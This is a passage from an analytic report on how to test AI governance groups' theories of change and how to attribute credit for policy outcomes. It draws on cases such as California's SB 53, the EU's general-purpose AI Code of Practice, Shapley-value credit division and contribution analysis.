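The field-building theory can be tested by measuring a group's competence and connections. To test competence, a funder could give the group's researchers an unfamiliar policy question and a week to answer it, then ask outside experts to compare the result with a generalist's answer without knowing who wrote which. To test connections, the group could log each time an official asks for advice unprompted. If after three years the researchers' answers are no better than the generalist's and no official has asked for advice unprompted, the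 theory has failed for that group.

The 80 per cent figure also dates from 2020. Dafoe notes that the product model fits better as particular problems become clearer and require a written solution, with the drafting of a constitution for an important new institution as the extreme case. Legislators have since drafted and passed rules for the most capable models. By his reasoning, written products should count for more now than they did then, so a group that still relies on the old estimate needs a new argument for it.

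### Two published theories

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a London research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018 to make data and AI "work for people and society". Its *Strategy 2021–24* uses the words "so that" to link each kind of work to a change in what other people do. For example, Ada tries to shape policy so that policymakers change their policies, technology companies adopt better practices, and regulators write and enforce new rules. This is a good way to draft a theory of change, because the author has to say what a report should lead others to do, not just that it will be published.

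Each of the strategy's six goals also has a list headed "How will we know if we've succeeded?" Some entries are close to testable, such as the expectation that public-sector bodies will adopt best practice in auditing and impact assessment. But a single council could arguably satisfy that expectation, so an evaluator would still want a number and a deadline. An example would be "By the end of 2024, five government departments will publish an impact assessment before they deploy an algorithm", a target that could be missed. Other entries describe Ada's own work, such as leading the field in research on emerging technologies, and would not show that anybody else had changed.

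The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* has four objectives and no such lists. It keeps a general theory of impact, in which Ada seeks change in five areas: policy and law, practice, understanding, attitudes, and capability. Ada acknowledges that any significant impact will come from its work alongside that of others. This is realistic, but the new strategy is harder to refute than the old one. An organisation that looks for signs of impact in five broad areas over three years will probably find some even if its work made little difference.

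Gradient Institute, a non-profit in Sydney, has a simpler theory. Its *2025 Impact Report* describes a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what decision-makers understand about them. The institute tries to improve that understanding through research and teaching, and it also advocates rules and organisational systems that require or reward attention to the science. Decision-makers who understand AI and have reason to pay attention to the science should then be more likely to make decisions that help society.

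The assumption that better understanding changes decisions most needs testing. A bank executive may understand exactly how a model could fail and still deploy it because a competitor already has. Gradient names competition and political pressure among the causes of bad decisions, and its advocacy is meant to address them.

Gradient's published numbers don't test the assumption. It counts 45 education sessions, more than 4,500 people reached and 27,000 interactions with its guidance. The chief executive concludes in a letter that the year's work shows the gap in understanding can be narrowed, but none of these figures measures what anyone understood. A short quiz before and after a session would measure understanding. Comparing the choices that trained and untrained managers make about the same hypothetical AI system would come closer to measuring their real decisions.

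Gradient's most promising case for a fuller test is the guidance on adopting AI that it wrote with Australia's National AI Centre. The government published the guidance in October 2025 as its official advice to businesses. An evaluator could survey a sample of firms to find out whether those that follow its six practices have caught problems that the others missed. If there is no difference, Gradient will have influenced the official advice without helping the firms that follow it.

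### Research that changes how officials think

Ada's "understanding" and Gradient's "gap" both refer to a kind of influence that Carol Weiss, an American scholar of evaluation, studied for much of her career. She found that research rarely has an *instrumental* use, in which an official reads a study and makes a decision because of it. More often it has a *conceptual* use, in which ideas from many studies gradually change how officials see a problem. As she put it in 1977, in a line that Carrie Conaway quotes, officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Weiss called this the enlightenment model.

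She had good reason to doubt that direct use would be common. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 article, a study can decide a policy only if eight conditions hold at once. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and a clear idea of what information is missing. The research must fit the available choices, reach clear and well-supported findings, arrive while officials are still deciding, and avoid offending strong political interests. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 17 per cent of the time. Carter's briefing on Soviet weapons met all or nearly all of them, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

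A group that counts only direct uses will therefore underestimate its influence. But conceptual influence is very easy to claim and hard to verify, because it leaves no clause in a bill, has no date and may take a decade. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) concludes that researchers cannot observe how officials think, and that officials probably cannot distinguish sharply between the ways they use research.

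Weiss's own work on DARE, an American programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs, shows the difficulty. Randomised evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, yet most school districts kept the programme. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, class notes from a talk by Weiss, describes her interviews in 16 districts across four states. Many of the districts had cut back or dropped DARE, but only about eight years after the first evidence. Weiss thought the research had eventually influenced them. She also said that teenage drug use no longer seemed a crisis, which might have ended some of the programmes by itself. If all the districts had kept DARE, a believer in slow enlightenment could still have argued that eight years was too soon to see an effect.

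To make a claim of conceptual influence testable, a group has to specify in advance the idea, the officials it expects to adopt it and a deadline. For example, it might predict that within three years staff at the regulator will treat AI incidents as airlines treat near-misses, as something to report and learn from even when nobody is hurt. It can record how staff describe incidents now and check again later, and it can compare the teams it worked with to teams it never met. If both groups of teams change equally, the idea probably came from elsewhere. DEGRP's *Impact guidance note*, from a British programme that funds research on economic growth in poor countries, asks grantees for a "plausible and distinct contribution" to decisions. Most claims of conceptual influence are plausible, so the main test is whether the contribution was distinct.

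It also matters which officials a group is trying to influence. Weiss found that enlightenment, in which research slowly changes how officials think, was much less common in the US Congress than in government agencies, because members of Congress read for only about ten minutes a day and learn mostly by talking to people. A group that hopes to influence senators this way should explain how its ideas will reach them other than by senators reading its papers.

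### Who reads the papers?

The former head of the Center for AI Policy makes this point about most academic-style research on AI governance. He thinks it is unclear who is supposed to read these papers, why reading them would change what those people do, and why that change would make an AI catastrophe less likely. Funders can count a paper's citations or ask other researchers whether it is insightful, but in his view neither has much to do with saving the world. He also asks why the field needs more good ideas when it already has a dozen that nobody is acting on.

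Research may matter most when its reader is about to campaign for a policy that would do harm. In 2020 Open Philanthropy said it funded research partly because of *sign uncertainty*, meaning that it often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm in the long run. For example, tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

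Open Philanthropy's own example shows what research could be worth in this position. A $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

If a study could show beforehand whether the grant would do harm, the funder would decline it in those cases, and the expected value would rise to 40 units. A study that detected the harm only half the time would still raise it to 30. Either study could have this effect even if no legislator read it, as long as one grantmaker and one campaign director did.

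Dafoe argues that research prepares people for decisions they can't yet foresee. He thinks any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that trying to write one is good preparation. He compares this to the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped scientists such as Leo Szilard see the danger early. But the negotiations depended on details that Wells could not have known, from the politics of Eastern Europe to the personalities of the negotiators. By then, the US government needed people who understood both the physics and the diplomacy and whom the president would listen to.

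Together these answers justify much exploratory work, but not every paper. A researcher studying whether a policy would backfire should be able to name the campaign that would change its plans. More open-ended work can't meet that standard for each paper, so a funder should judge many papers together. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of changing an important decision, a group that wrote 20 would have a 12 per cent chance of changing none, so that result could easily be bad luck. For 40 papers the chance is about 1.5 per cent. A group that has written 40 papers and can't identify a decision they changed should conclude that its papers are less useful than it thought.

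### From policy to benefit

Most theories of change in this field do not cover what happens after a law passes. Informed people disagree most about this remaining link, from a policy to better outcomes for people. Weiss doubted that influential ideas were always good ones. The slow process that spreads sound research also spreads work that is oversimplified or wrong, and she remarked that the result may be "endarkenment".

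AI model evaluations may be an example of a successful idea that does harm. Apollo Research and METR, which are non-profits, and the UK's AI Security Institute test new models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. This testing has become one of the most prominent activities in AI safety, but an adviser to ControlAI argued in 2026 that its success has mainly benefited the AI companies. Testing reduces risk only if somebody must act on a bad result, and he knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. He also claimed that testing has shifted the burden of proof, so that outsiders now have to show that a model is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. The testers depend on the companies for access to their models and exchange staff with them, which gives the testers reasons to stay on good terms.

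He could make this case because Apollo had published its theory of change, which starts by assuming that regulations require independent audits and require action when the results are worrying. He thanked Apollo for writing these assumptions down, then argued that both are false.

Critics replied that such regulations exist, and listed the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. One added that evaluators had helped get these laws passed. Another pointed out that testing is easier to require by law when competent testers already exist. The adviser has an interest in the question, since he recommends that funders support ControlAI and similar campaigns instead.

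The critics are right that the adviser overstates how little regulation there is, but a law that mentions testing is not enough to meet Apollo's second assumption. The useful test is whether any authority makes a company delay, change or withdraw a model because of what an evaluator found. The EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since the second half of 2026, so it is too early to say the theory has failed. If, after several years of enforcement, evaluators have reported serious dangers and every model has still been released on schedule, the adviser will have been largely right.

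### Scoring three policies year by year

A policy can also disappear. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

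Suppose that at the end of each year a reviewer had scored the groups that worked on these policies only on whether the policies were in force.

| End of | Executive order | California bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Success: the president signed it | Nothing to score |
| 2024 | Success: agencies are carrying it out | Failure: the governor vetoed SB 1047 |
| 2025 | Failure: the new president revoked it | Success: the governor signed SB 53 |
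| 2026 | Failure | Success: SB 53 came into force in January |

A funder who used these scores to decide which grants to renew at the end of 2024 would have kept funding the federal work three weeks before the order was revoked, and stopped funding the Californian work nine months before it succeeded.

The 2023 reviewer could have done better without knowing the future, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature and an election was a year away. Suppose the reviewer gave the order an even chance of surviving the next inauguration. It would then last either 1.2 years or, if it survived, at least 5.2, so its expected life was about

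0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 3.2 years.

On these invented figures, a law with the same content that would last ten years is worth as much as the order if it has a 32 per cent chance of passing. A group choosing between such a law and an order that the president was sure to sign should therefore have been roughly indifferent, although the order would have looked far better in its annual report.

The 2025 reviewer would be wrong to give the order no credit. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute that did much of the testing work under the order, and the new administration kept the institute under another name. The standards agency's guidance on generative AI also remained in place after the order ended. If the theory of change had listed these as separate outcomes from the beginning, the reviewer could have seen which parts lasted.

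For SB 1047, a reviewer at the end of 2024 should have asked which step in the theory of change failed. Both houses of the legislature had passed the bill before Governor Newsom vetoed it, so the theory was largely right about every step before his decision. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were, and he appointed experts to advise on an alternative. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down.

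Supporters of SB 1047 can now describe the vetoed bill as groundwork for SB 53. They may be right, but if a group would count either passage or a veto as progress, neither outcome could be evidence against its theory of change. The claim would be much stronger if the group had written in October 2024 that it expected a narrower bill to pass within 18 months and would otherwise treat the campaign as a failure.

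By the end of 2026 a reviewer can begin to assess whether SB 53 has been beneficial. Several of the largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the existence of those documents is weak evidence of benefit. Better evidence would be a developer that kept a burdensome commitment because breaking it had become illegal, or an incident report that led somebody to fix something. The score will also depend on whose theory of change the reviewer is testing. SB 53 gave groups that wanted transparency most of what they asked for, but gave very little to groups that think developers will be careful only if they must submit to outside audits. A group with the second view should give the law a lower score, even if it helped to write it.

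## Why influence on policy is hard to attribute

A reviewer who gives SB 53 a high score still has to decide how much credit each group that worked on it deserves. That means comparing the law California passed with the one it would have passed without that group, and nobody can observe the second law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a good case for studying this problem because many people shaped it, several organisations have described their part in it, and its drafts are public.

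### Who shaped the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts developed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Nine of them, three chairs and six vice-chairs, led the work on the safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, 2025). One of the vice-chairs is Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research.

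The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, chose and gave legal advice to the experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice for these models. By the time of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs had received 427 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 responses to their first draft. National governments followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board. The companies that would have to follow the code met the chairs in separate workshops. Three consultancies helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The group's *Coded for Privileged Access* points out that all three consultancies had ties to the large technology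 companies.

Organisations describe their own roles in very different terms. GovAI reports only that Anderljung was a vice-chair and that other staff gave the Commission expert opinions on the scope of the Act. LawAI reports that its director had a "unique legal advisory role" for the AI Office on the safety and security chapter, and that its EU team has "contributed significantly" to putting the Act into practice. A European committee of the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, made recommendations at the Commission's invitation. ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the code incorporates several of them. HackerOne, a security company, recommended red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). HackerOne's *The EU's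 GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the final text includes many of the company's recommendations.

All four accounts could be accurate, because none of them says what the code would have contained if the organisation had stayed away.

### Five causal problems

Several groups often push the same idea. While HackerOne was recommending vulnerability disclosure, GovAI researchers were contributing to a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. If the drafters had read either, they might not have needed the other. Legislators had also settled a good deal before anyone commented. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the Act itself obliges providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure cybersecurity. The Act also requires adversarial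 testing, or red teaming. The code would therefore have covered red teaming in some form even if HackerOne had never written to the drafters, though perhaps in less detail.

An official may also have agreed with a group before it approached them, and wanted its support to persuade somebody else. A group that urged Senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier AI in 2025, for example, was lobbying someone who had got a stronger bill through the legislature the year before. Officials like this are common. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry et al., 2009), a study of American lobbying, found that about 40 per cent of the active advocates on an issue were themselves government officials. A group can still make a difference by helping such an official to win, but it should not claim to have supplied the idea. The Commission's invitation to the ACM is also ambiguous, because the Commission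 may have wanted either new ideas or a respected society's endorsement of what it already planned.

The source of an idea is even harder to identify when everyone involved belongs to the same community. Three of the six vice-chairs on the safety and security chapter had worked inside the UK government, according to the Commission's biographies of the drafters (reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2024). They included Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK's AI Safety Institute. In January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the code, GovAI published a paper on infrastructure for AI agents that both men had co-written. If they both favoured the same measure, a reviewer might trace it to either of them when both had picked it up from colleagues. Removing GovAI from the drafting in 2024 might then have changed very little, because other people involved held similar views.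 But if GovAI had never existed, those people might have thought differently. The size of its influence depends on which of these counterfactuals the reviewer uses.

The code's effects will also arrive late. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models but only from 2027 for existing ones, and Marcelin and Apraxine expect technical standards to supplement the code within a few years. A company that carries out a careful risk assessment in 2028 might be following the code, the newer standards, Californian law or a policy it adopted before any of them. Even if a reviewer could prove that Anderljung wrote the relevant measure, they would still have to show that the company did the assessment because of it.

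Much of the advice that AI governance organisations give is confidential. GovAI gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks in 2025, and LawAI briefed legislative staff and reviewed proposed policies, mostly without publishing what they said. The European Commission promised to share minutes of its workshops with companies on the EU AI Code of Practice with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies again got privileged access as the drafting was ending. An outsider who counts published submissions will give too much credit to groups that publish their advice and too little to those that give it privately.

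### What a seat at the table proves

Anderljung's appointment shows that the AI Office thought him competent and independent, and that he had many chances to affect the text. It does not show that he changed any particular sentence. If he had declined, the AI Office would presumably have appointed another applicant, so his influence is the difference between the chapter as it stands and the one that person would have helped to write. GovAI's share is even less certain, because the AI Office appointed the drafters as individual experts. GovAI deserves credit to the extent that it gave him time, research or ideas that he would not have had in another job.

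The drafters' powers were also limited. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs say they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest obligations. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. They could ask the Commission to raise the threshold but could not raise it themselves. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel because they thought existing law left a gap.

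Companies had a different kind of power, since they could refuse to sign. One participant from civil society told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without the companies' signatures would be "a joke". Meta eventually refused. A vice-chair who wanted the others to sign had reason to concede some points, so even a measure he drafted may reflect what companies would accept more than what he wanted.

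Evidence about particular changes is more useful than evidence about who attended. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to stop treating large-scale illegal discrimination as a risk that every signatory must assess. In the third draft, that risk had moved to a list of risks for "potential consideration". A specific request followed by a matching change is fairly good evidence of influence, but not proof, because the Commission had by then promised a lighter approach to regulation and the drafters may have had their own reasons for the move.

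Dates can at least rule out some causes. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported at the end of April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. The third draft had appeared on 11 March. If the letter was as recent as the report suggests, it may have affected the final version but cannot explain the third draft's change on discrimination. GovAI could make a similar case if it had a dated memo in which Anderljung proposed a measure that was missing from one draft and present in the next.

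### Two rules for dividing credit

Even when people agree about what caused a policy, they may disagree about how to divide the credit. Suppose a policy worth 1 unit requires an official and at least one of two research groups, A and B. The official cannot write the proposal, but either group can write it equally well. All three take part, and the policy passes.

A participant's *counterfactual credit* is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without them. Without the official there would be no policy, so the official's credit is 1 − 0 = 1. Without A, group B would have written the proposal and the policy would have passed anyway, so A's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. B's credit is also 0, because the policy would have passed without B too.

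The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the *Shapley value* to divide the gains from cooperation. Each participant's share is the value they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time. With three participants, there are six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the policy possible |
| --- | --- |
| Official, A, B | A |
| Official, B, A | B |
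| A, official, B | Official |
| A, B, official | Official |
| B, official, A | Official |
| B, A, official | Official |

Of the six orders in which the three can join, the official adds the whole unit in four and each group adds it in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for the official and 1/6 for each group. Sempere (2019) gets the same split in *Shapley values* for an employer with one vacancy and two equally good applicants.

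If the policy instead needs both groups, perhaps because A understands the technology and B can draft a bill, removing any participant would stop it, so each participant's counterfactual credit is 1. In the Shapley calculation, whoever joins last adds the whole unit. Each participant is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a credit of 1/3.

| What the policy needs | Rule | Official | A | B | Sum |
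| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The official and either group | Counterfactual | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The official and either group | Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| The official and both groups | Counterfactual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The official and both groups | Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The counterfactual credits in the third row sum to 3, although there is only one policy. Each participant could truthfully write in an annual report that the policy would have failed without them, and a funder who added up the reports would count the policy three times. Counterfactual credits can also sum to less than what was achieved. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently. Each would get zero credit, because the other would still have invented it.

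Shapley values sum to the value of the whole. They give equal credit to participants who contribute equally, and none to a participant who never adds anything. When a participant contributes to two separate projects, the credit for both together is the sum of the credit for each. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties.

### Which rule to use

Counterfactual credit is useful for deciding what to do next. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to renew A's grant and is certain that B would write the proposal without A. A's work on this policy then adds nothing, and the money would do more good elsewhere. If B has only an 80 per cent chance of delivering a proposal, A adds an expected 0.2 units as a backup, assuming A would certainly deliver.

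But the funder must apply the rule to the whole decision. If one funder supports both groups, sees that each has a credit of zero and cuts both, the policy fails. The value of funding both groups rather than neither is 1. This mistake is a real danger in AI governance, where a few funders pay for most of the groups. Funders who cannot see each other's plans could also make it if each cut a different group, believing the other was safe.

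Shapley values are better suited to dividing a fixed amount of credit after the fact. Two groups might use them to share a prize, or a funder might use them to add up its grantees' results without counting the same law several times. They can also discourage groups from joining a project just because each member can claim the full result. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or fund separate projects worth 10 each. A donor who maximises counterfactual credit prefers the joint project, which gives each donor 15, although the separate projects would produce 20 in total. The joint project gives each donor a Shapley value of only 7.5, so a donor who maximises Shapley value would fund a separate project instead.

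*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate, but there are good reasons to disagree.

Choosing projects by their Shapley value can lead an organisation to pick the wrong one. Suppose A and B could each secure a clause worth 3 units on their own, and B is already certain to do so. A could help with the clause or take up a neglected project worth 1. If A joins B, they share the credit and A gets 1.5, so joining has the higher Shapley value for A. But joining produces 3 units in total, while taking up the neglected project would produce 4. Sempere argues informally that if everyone maximised their Shapley value per dollar, they would also maximise the total good done per dollar. This is a counterexample if the two options cost A the same.

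The results also depend on whom the evaluator counts as a participant, as Sempere acknowledges. If a committee chair and a governor, who must both agree, replace the single official in the original example, there are 24 possible orders. A makes the policy possible only in the two where A comes third and B last, so A's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12 even though A's work hasn't changed. A group that wanted a bigger share could describe the government as one participant and its own coalition as several.

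The most serious practical objection is that calculating Shapley values requires far more information than anybody has. For three participants, the evaluator must know what each of eight possible combinations would have achieved, including the one with no participants. For the 13 chairs and vice-chairs of the code, there are 2^13, or 8,192, combinations, before counting any company or government. The evaluator usually cannot establish even one of these counterfactuals with confidence. The Shapley value divides credit among known causes but does not help identify them. For most AI governance organisations, the useful part of the exercise is listing who else was necessary and who could have replaced them, and fractions calculated from guesses would add little to that list.

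### How political scientists measure influence

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure lobbyists' influence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods and finds that each tends to err in a different way.

Process tracing follows the steps between a group's activity and the decision, using documents and interviews. It tends to underestimate influence, because a researcher who finds no evidence for one step may conclude that nothing happened there. If LawAI's director persuaded the AI Office of something in a private meeting, a strict process tracer without access to the notes would record no influence. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence and officials tend to deny that anyone influenced them. Dür also complains that the method has no fixed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. In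 one study he cites, oil companies prevented the EU from setting up an oil pollution compensation fund that they strongly opposed, yet the study concluded that they were not particularly influential because they had affected only technical questions.

Another method is to ask participants or well-informed observers who was influential. This is fairly simple and in principle covers every channel, including private conversations. But it measures reputation for influence, and people have reasons to distort their answers. Dür found that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists in European trade policy each complained about the other's power. The same thing happened with the code. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, while a source at a non-profit working on AI governance said that civil society felt "drowned out".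 A survey of participants could easily have found each side attributing more influence to the other.

The remaining method, which Dür calls preference attainment, compares the outcome with what each group wanted. One version measures how far a decision moved towards the group's position. In the invented example of the incident-reporting law, the research group wants a three-day deadline. If the committee's first draft says seven days and the final law says four, the group scores

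|3 − 7| − |3 − 4| = 3 days.

The method can detect influence that nobody saw, because the score does not depend on finding the meeting at which the committee changed its mind. But it tends to overestimate influence, because a group can also score well by luck. The committee might have shortened the deadline in response to a frightening incident, and every group that wanted a shorter one would score well. The same problem arises with LawAI's account of a Californian expert report on frontier AI. LawAI recommended substantive changes to the draft and was "satisfied" with the final version. This shows that the report ended up close to LawAI's preferences, but not that LawAI's comments influenced the experts.

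The method can make the opposite mistake when groups work against each other. If companies would otherwise have got the deadline extended to ten days, a group that kept it at seven had influence, but its score is |3 − 7| − |3 − 7| = 0. Versions that measure only closeness to the final outcome also understate the influence of groups with extreme demands. Dür suspects this is why one such study of the 1992 climate convention found that the United States had much less influence than the EU or Japan. ControlAI would have the same problem, because a treaty could move policy a long way towards a ban on superintelligence and still be closer to what moderate groups had asked for.

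Dür recommends combining methods, because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and this may offset the tendency of preference attainment to overestimate it. He admits that this takes more work and that a researcher may not know what to do when the results conflict, but a conflict can be informative. If the outcome moved towards a group's position but careful tracing with good access finds no contact between the group and the decision-makers, the most likely explanation is that somebody else moved it.

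### What lobbying studies say about money

The study by Baumgartner and colleagues remains one of the best sources of evidence on who gets what they want in Washington, mainly because of how they chose their cases. The team drew lobbying organisations from official disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to how much Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, pays for social workers in nursing homes. Journalists and other scholars tend to pick famous fights, in which lobbying is unusually visible. The team did more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

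Baumgartner and his colleagues identified 2,221 major advocates and sorted them into 214 "sides", each consisting of everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together. Usually one side wanted a change and another wanted to keep things as they were. On most issues, little changed. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of a side's success, and a better one than how much money it had. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors that "we were all shocked" to find no correlation between the money spent and which side won.

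*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), which used the same data, found that businesses and occupational organisations had a clear advantage in resources over other kinds of group. But *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) explains that rich and poor groups usually ended up on the same side, so the richest groups were not the most likely to win.

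A further million dollars might still achieve something. Advocates may spend most on the issues where they expect the hardest fight, which would hide a real effect of money. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the study with contrary evidence from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined more than 2,000 policy questions. They found that public opinion predicted policy much less well than did the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most. Both results could be true if a few very powerful groups often get their way but money makes little difference in a typical dispute. Gilens and Page measured agreement between positions and outcomes, so their result may partly reflect groups that wanted what officials were going to do anyway.

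For AI governance organisations, the finding about existing policy is more useful than the one about money. Most of them want new rules, and most attempts to change policy fail, so one failed bill is weak evidence about the quality of a group's work. For the same reason, groups that defend existing rules should be more careful about claiming success. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. LawAI briefed congressional staff on its legal problems and says it became a "go-to advisor" on the subject. The Senate then removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. LawAI does not claim to have caused the defeat. Anyone who did would need strong evidence, because the proposal might have failed anyway and no single vote was decisive in a margin that large. However, the House had already passed the moratorium, so it was a more serious threat than most proposals. The useful evidence would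 concern the weeks before the vote, when senators were still deciding and a legal memo could have changed what they did.

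## Methods for tracing a contribution to a policy

To find out whether a memo or paper changed what officials did, an evaluator has to reconstruct how the officials reached their decision. Evaluators and political scientists have several methods for this, most of which can be applied to a single law.

An invented case can illustrate these methods. The research group that wants AI developers to report serious incidents publishes a paper in March that defines a serious incident as "any event in which a safeguard fails, whether or not harm follows". In September a legislative committee releases a draft AI law with almost the same definition. The group would like to tell its funders that the committee took the definition from its paper. But an association of insurers also sent the committee a definition, and the committee's staff could have written their own.

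### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked for Canada's Auditor General, developed contribution analysis for managers who cannot run an experiment. His 2008 ILAC brief, *Contribution Analysis*, divides the method into six steps.

The group begins by stating the causal question. Mayne warns that asking how far a programme caused an outcome may not produce a meaningful answer when many factors affected it. He suggests asking whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. Here, the group could ask whether it can reasonably conclude that the committee's definition would have been different without the paper. It also has to decide how sure it needs to be. A director choosing the topic of the next paper can act on a fair guess, while a funder who may double a grant needs more certainty. Mayne also checks whether the claimed contribution is plausible.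 This one is, because one paper could well supply a definition, though it could hardly persuade a legislature to regulate AI in the first place.

The next step is to set out the theory of change, with its assumptions and risks. In this case, staff receive the paper, read it, prefer its definition to the others and copy it into the draft. This assumes that they had not settled on a definition before March. Mayne also separates what an organisation controls from what it influences directly and what it influences only indirectly. The group controls its paper, directly influences the staff it briefs, and only indirectly influences the members who will vote, so it should be more cautious about its effect on the vote than on the staff.

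The group then gathers existing evidence about the results, its assumptions and other influences. Its own records show that it emailed the paper to the committee's staff in April and briefed two of them in May. The committee's website shows that the insurers sent their definition, which also covers near misses, in June.

The group uses this evidence to write its contribution story, a short account of how the paper led to the definition. A first version might read, "Committee staff had no definition when we sent them our paper. Two of them came to our briefing, and the September draft uses our definition." The group can document the email, the briefing and the match in wording. It has no evidence that anybody consulted the paper while drafting, or that the staff had no definition of their own.

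Mayne's fifth step is to seek more evidence where the story is weakest, which here means testing rival explanations. The group compares the texts and finds that the insurers wrote about "malfunctions that cause or nearly cause a loss", so they probably did not supply the phrase about safeguards. It also phones a member of the committee's staff, who recalls that the chair had wanted the law to cover near misses ever since a hearing in February, a month before the paper came out.

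The last step is to revise the story. The group now writes, "The chair had already decided that the law should cover near misses. Our paper probably supplied the wording." This is less impressive than the first version, but a funder who calls the same member of staff won't hear anything that contradicts it. Mayne expects evaluators to test the revised story as well.

A group needs to do less of this work if others have already tested its theory of change well. In what Mayne calls a minimalist analysis, the evaluator confirms only that the organisation delivered its outputs, and relies on the theory of change to infer their effects. That is enough for a vaccination programme, because earlier programmes have shown that the vaccine produces immunity. A group that publishes a policy paper needs at least what Mayne calls an analysis of direct influence, because officials ignore most of the papers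 they receive. This requires evidence that officials changed what they did and that the group contributed to the change.

The main bias of contribution analysis is towards the story the group already believes. The people who wrote the theory of change usually collect the evidence for it, and they can stop as soon as the account sounds convincing, because the method has no fixed rule for how much evidence is enough. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide from a consultancy that evaluates advocacy campaigns, says that the firm's evaluators have not managed to carry out all six steps fully or in order. When they asked an audience of evaluators whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand. A funder who reads that a grantee used contribution analysis should therefore check whether the grantee names a rival explanation and gives evidence against it.

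### Process tracing and its four tests

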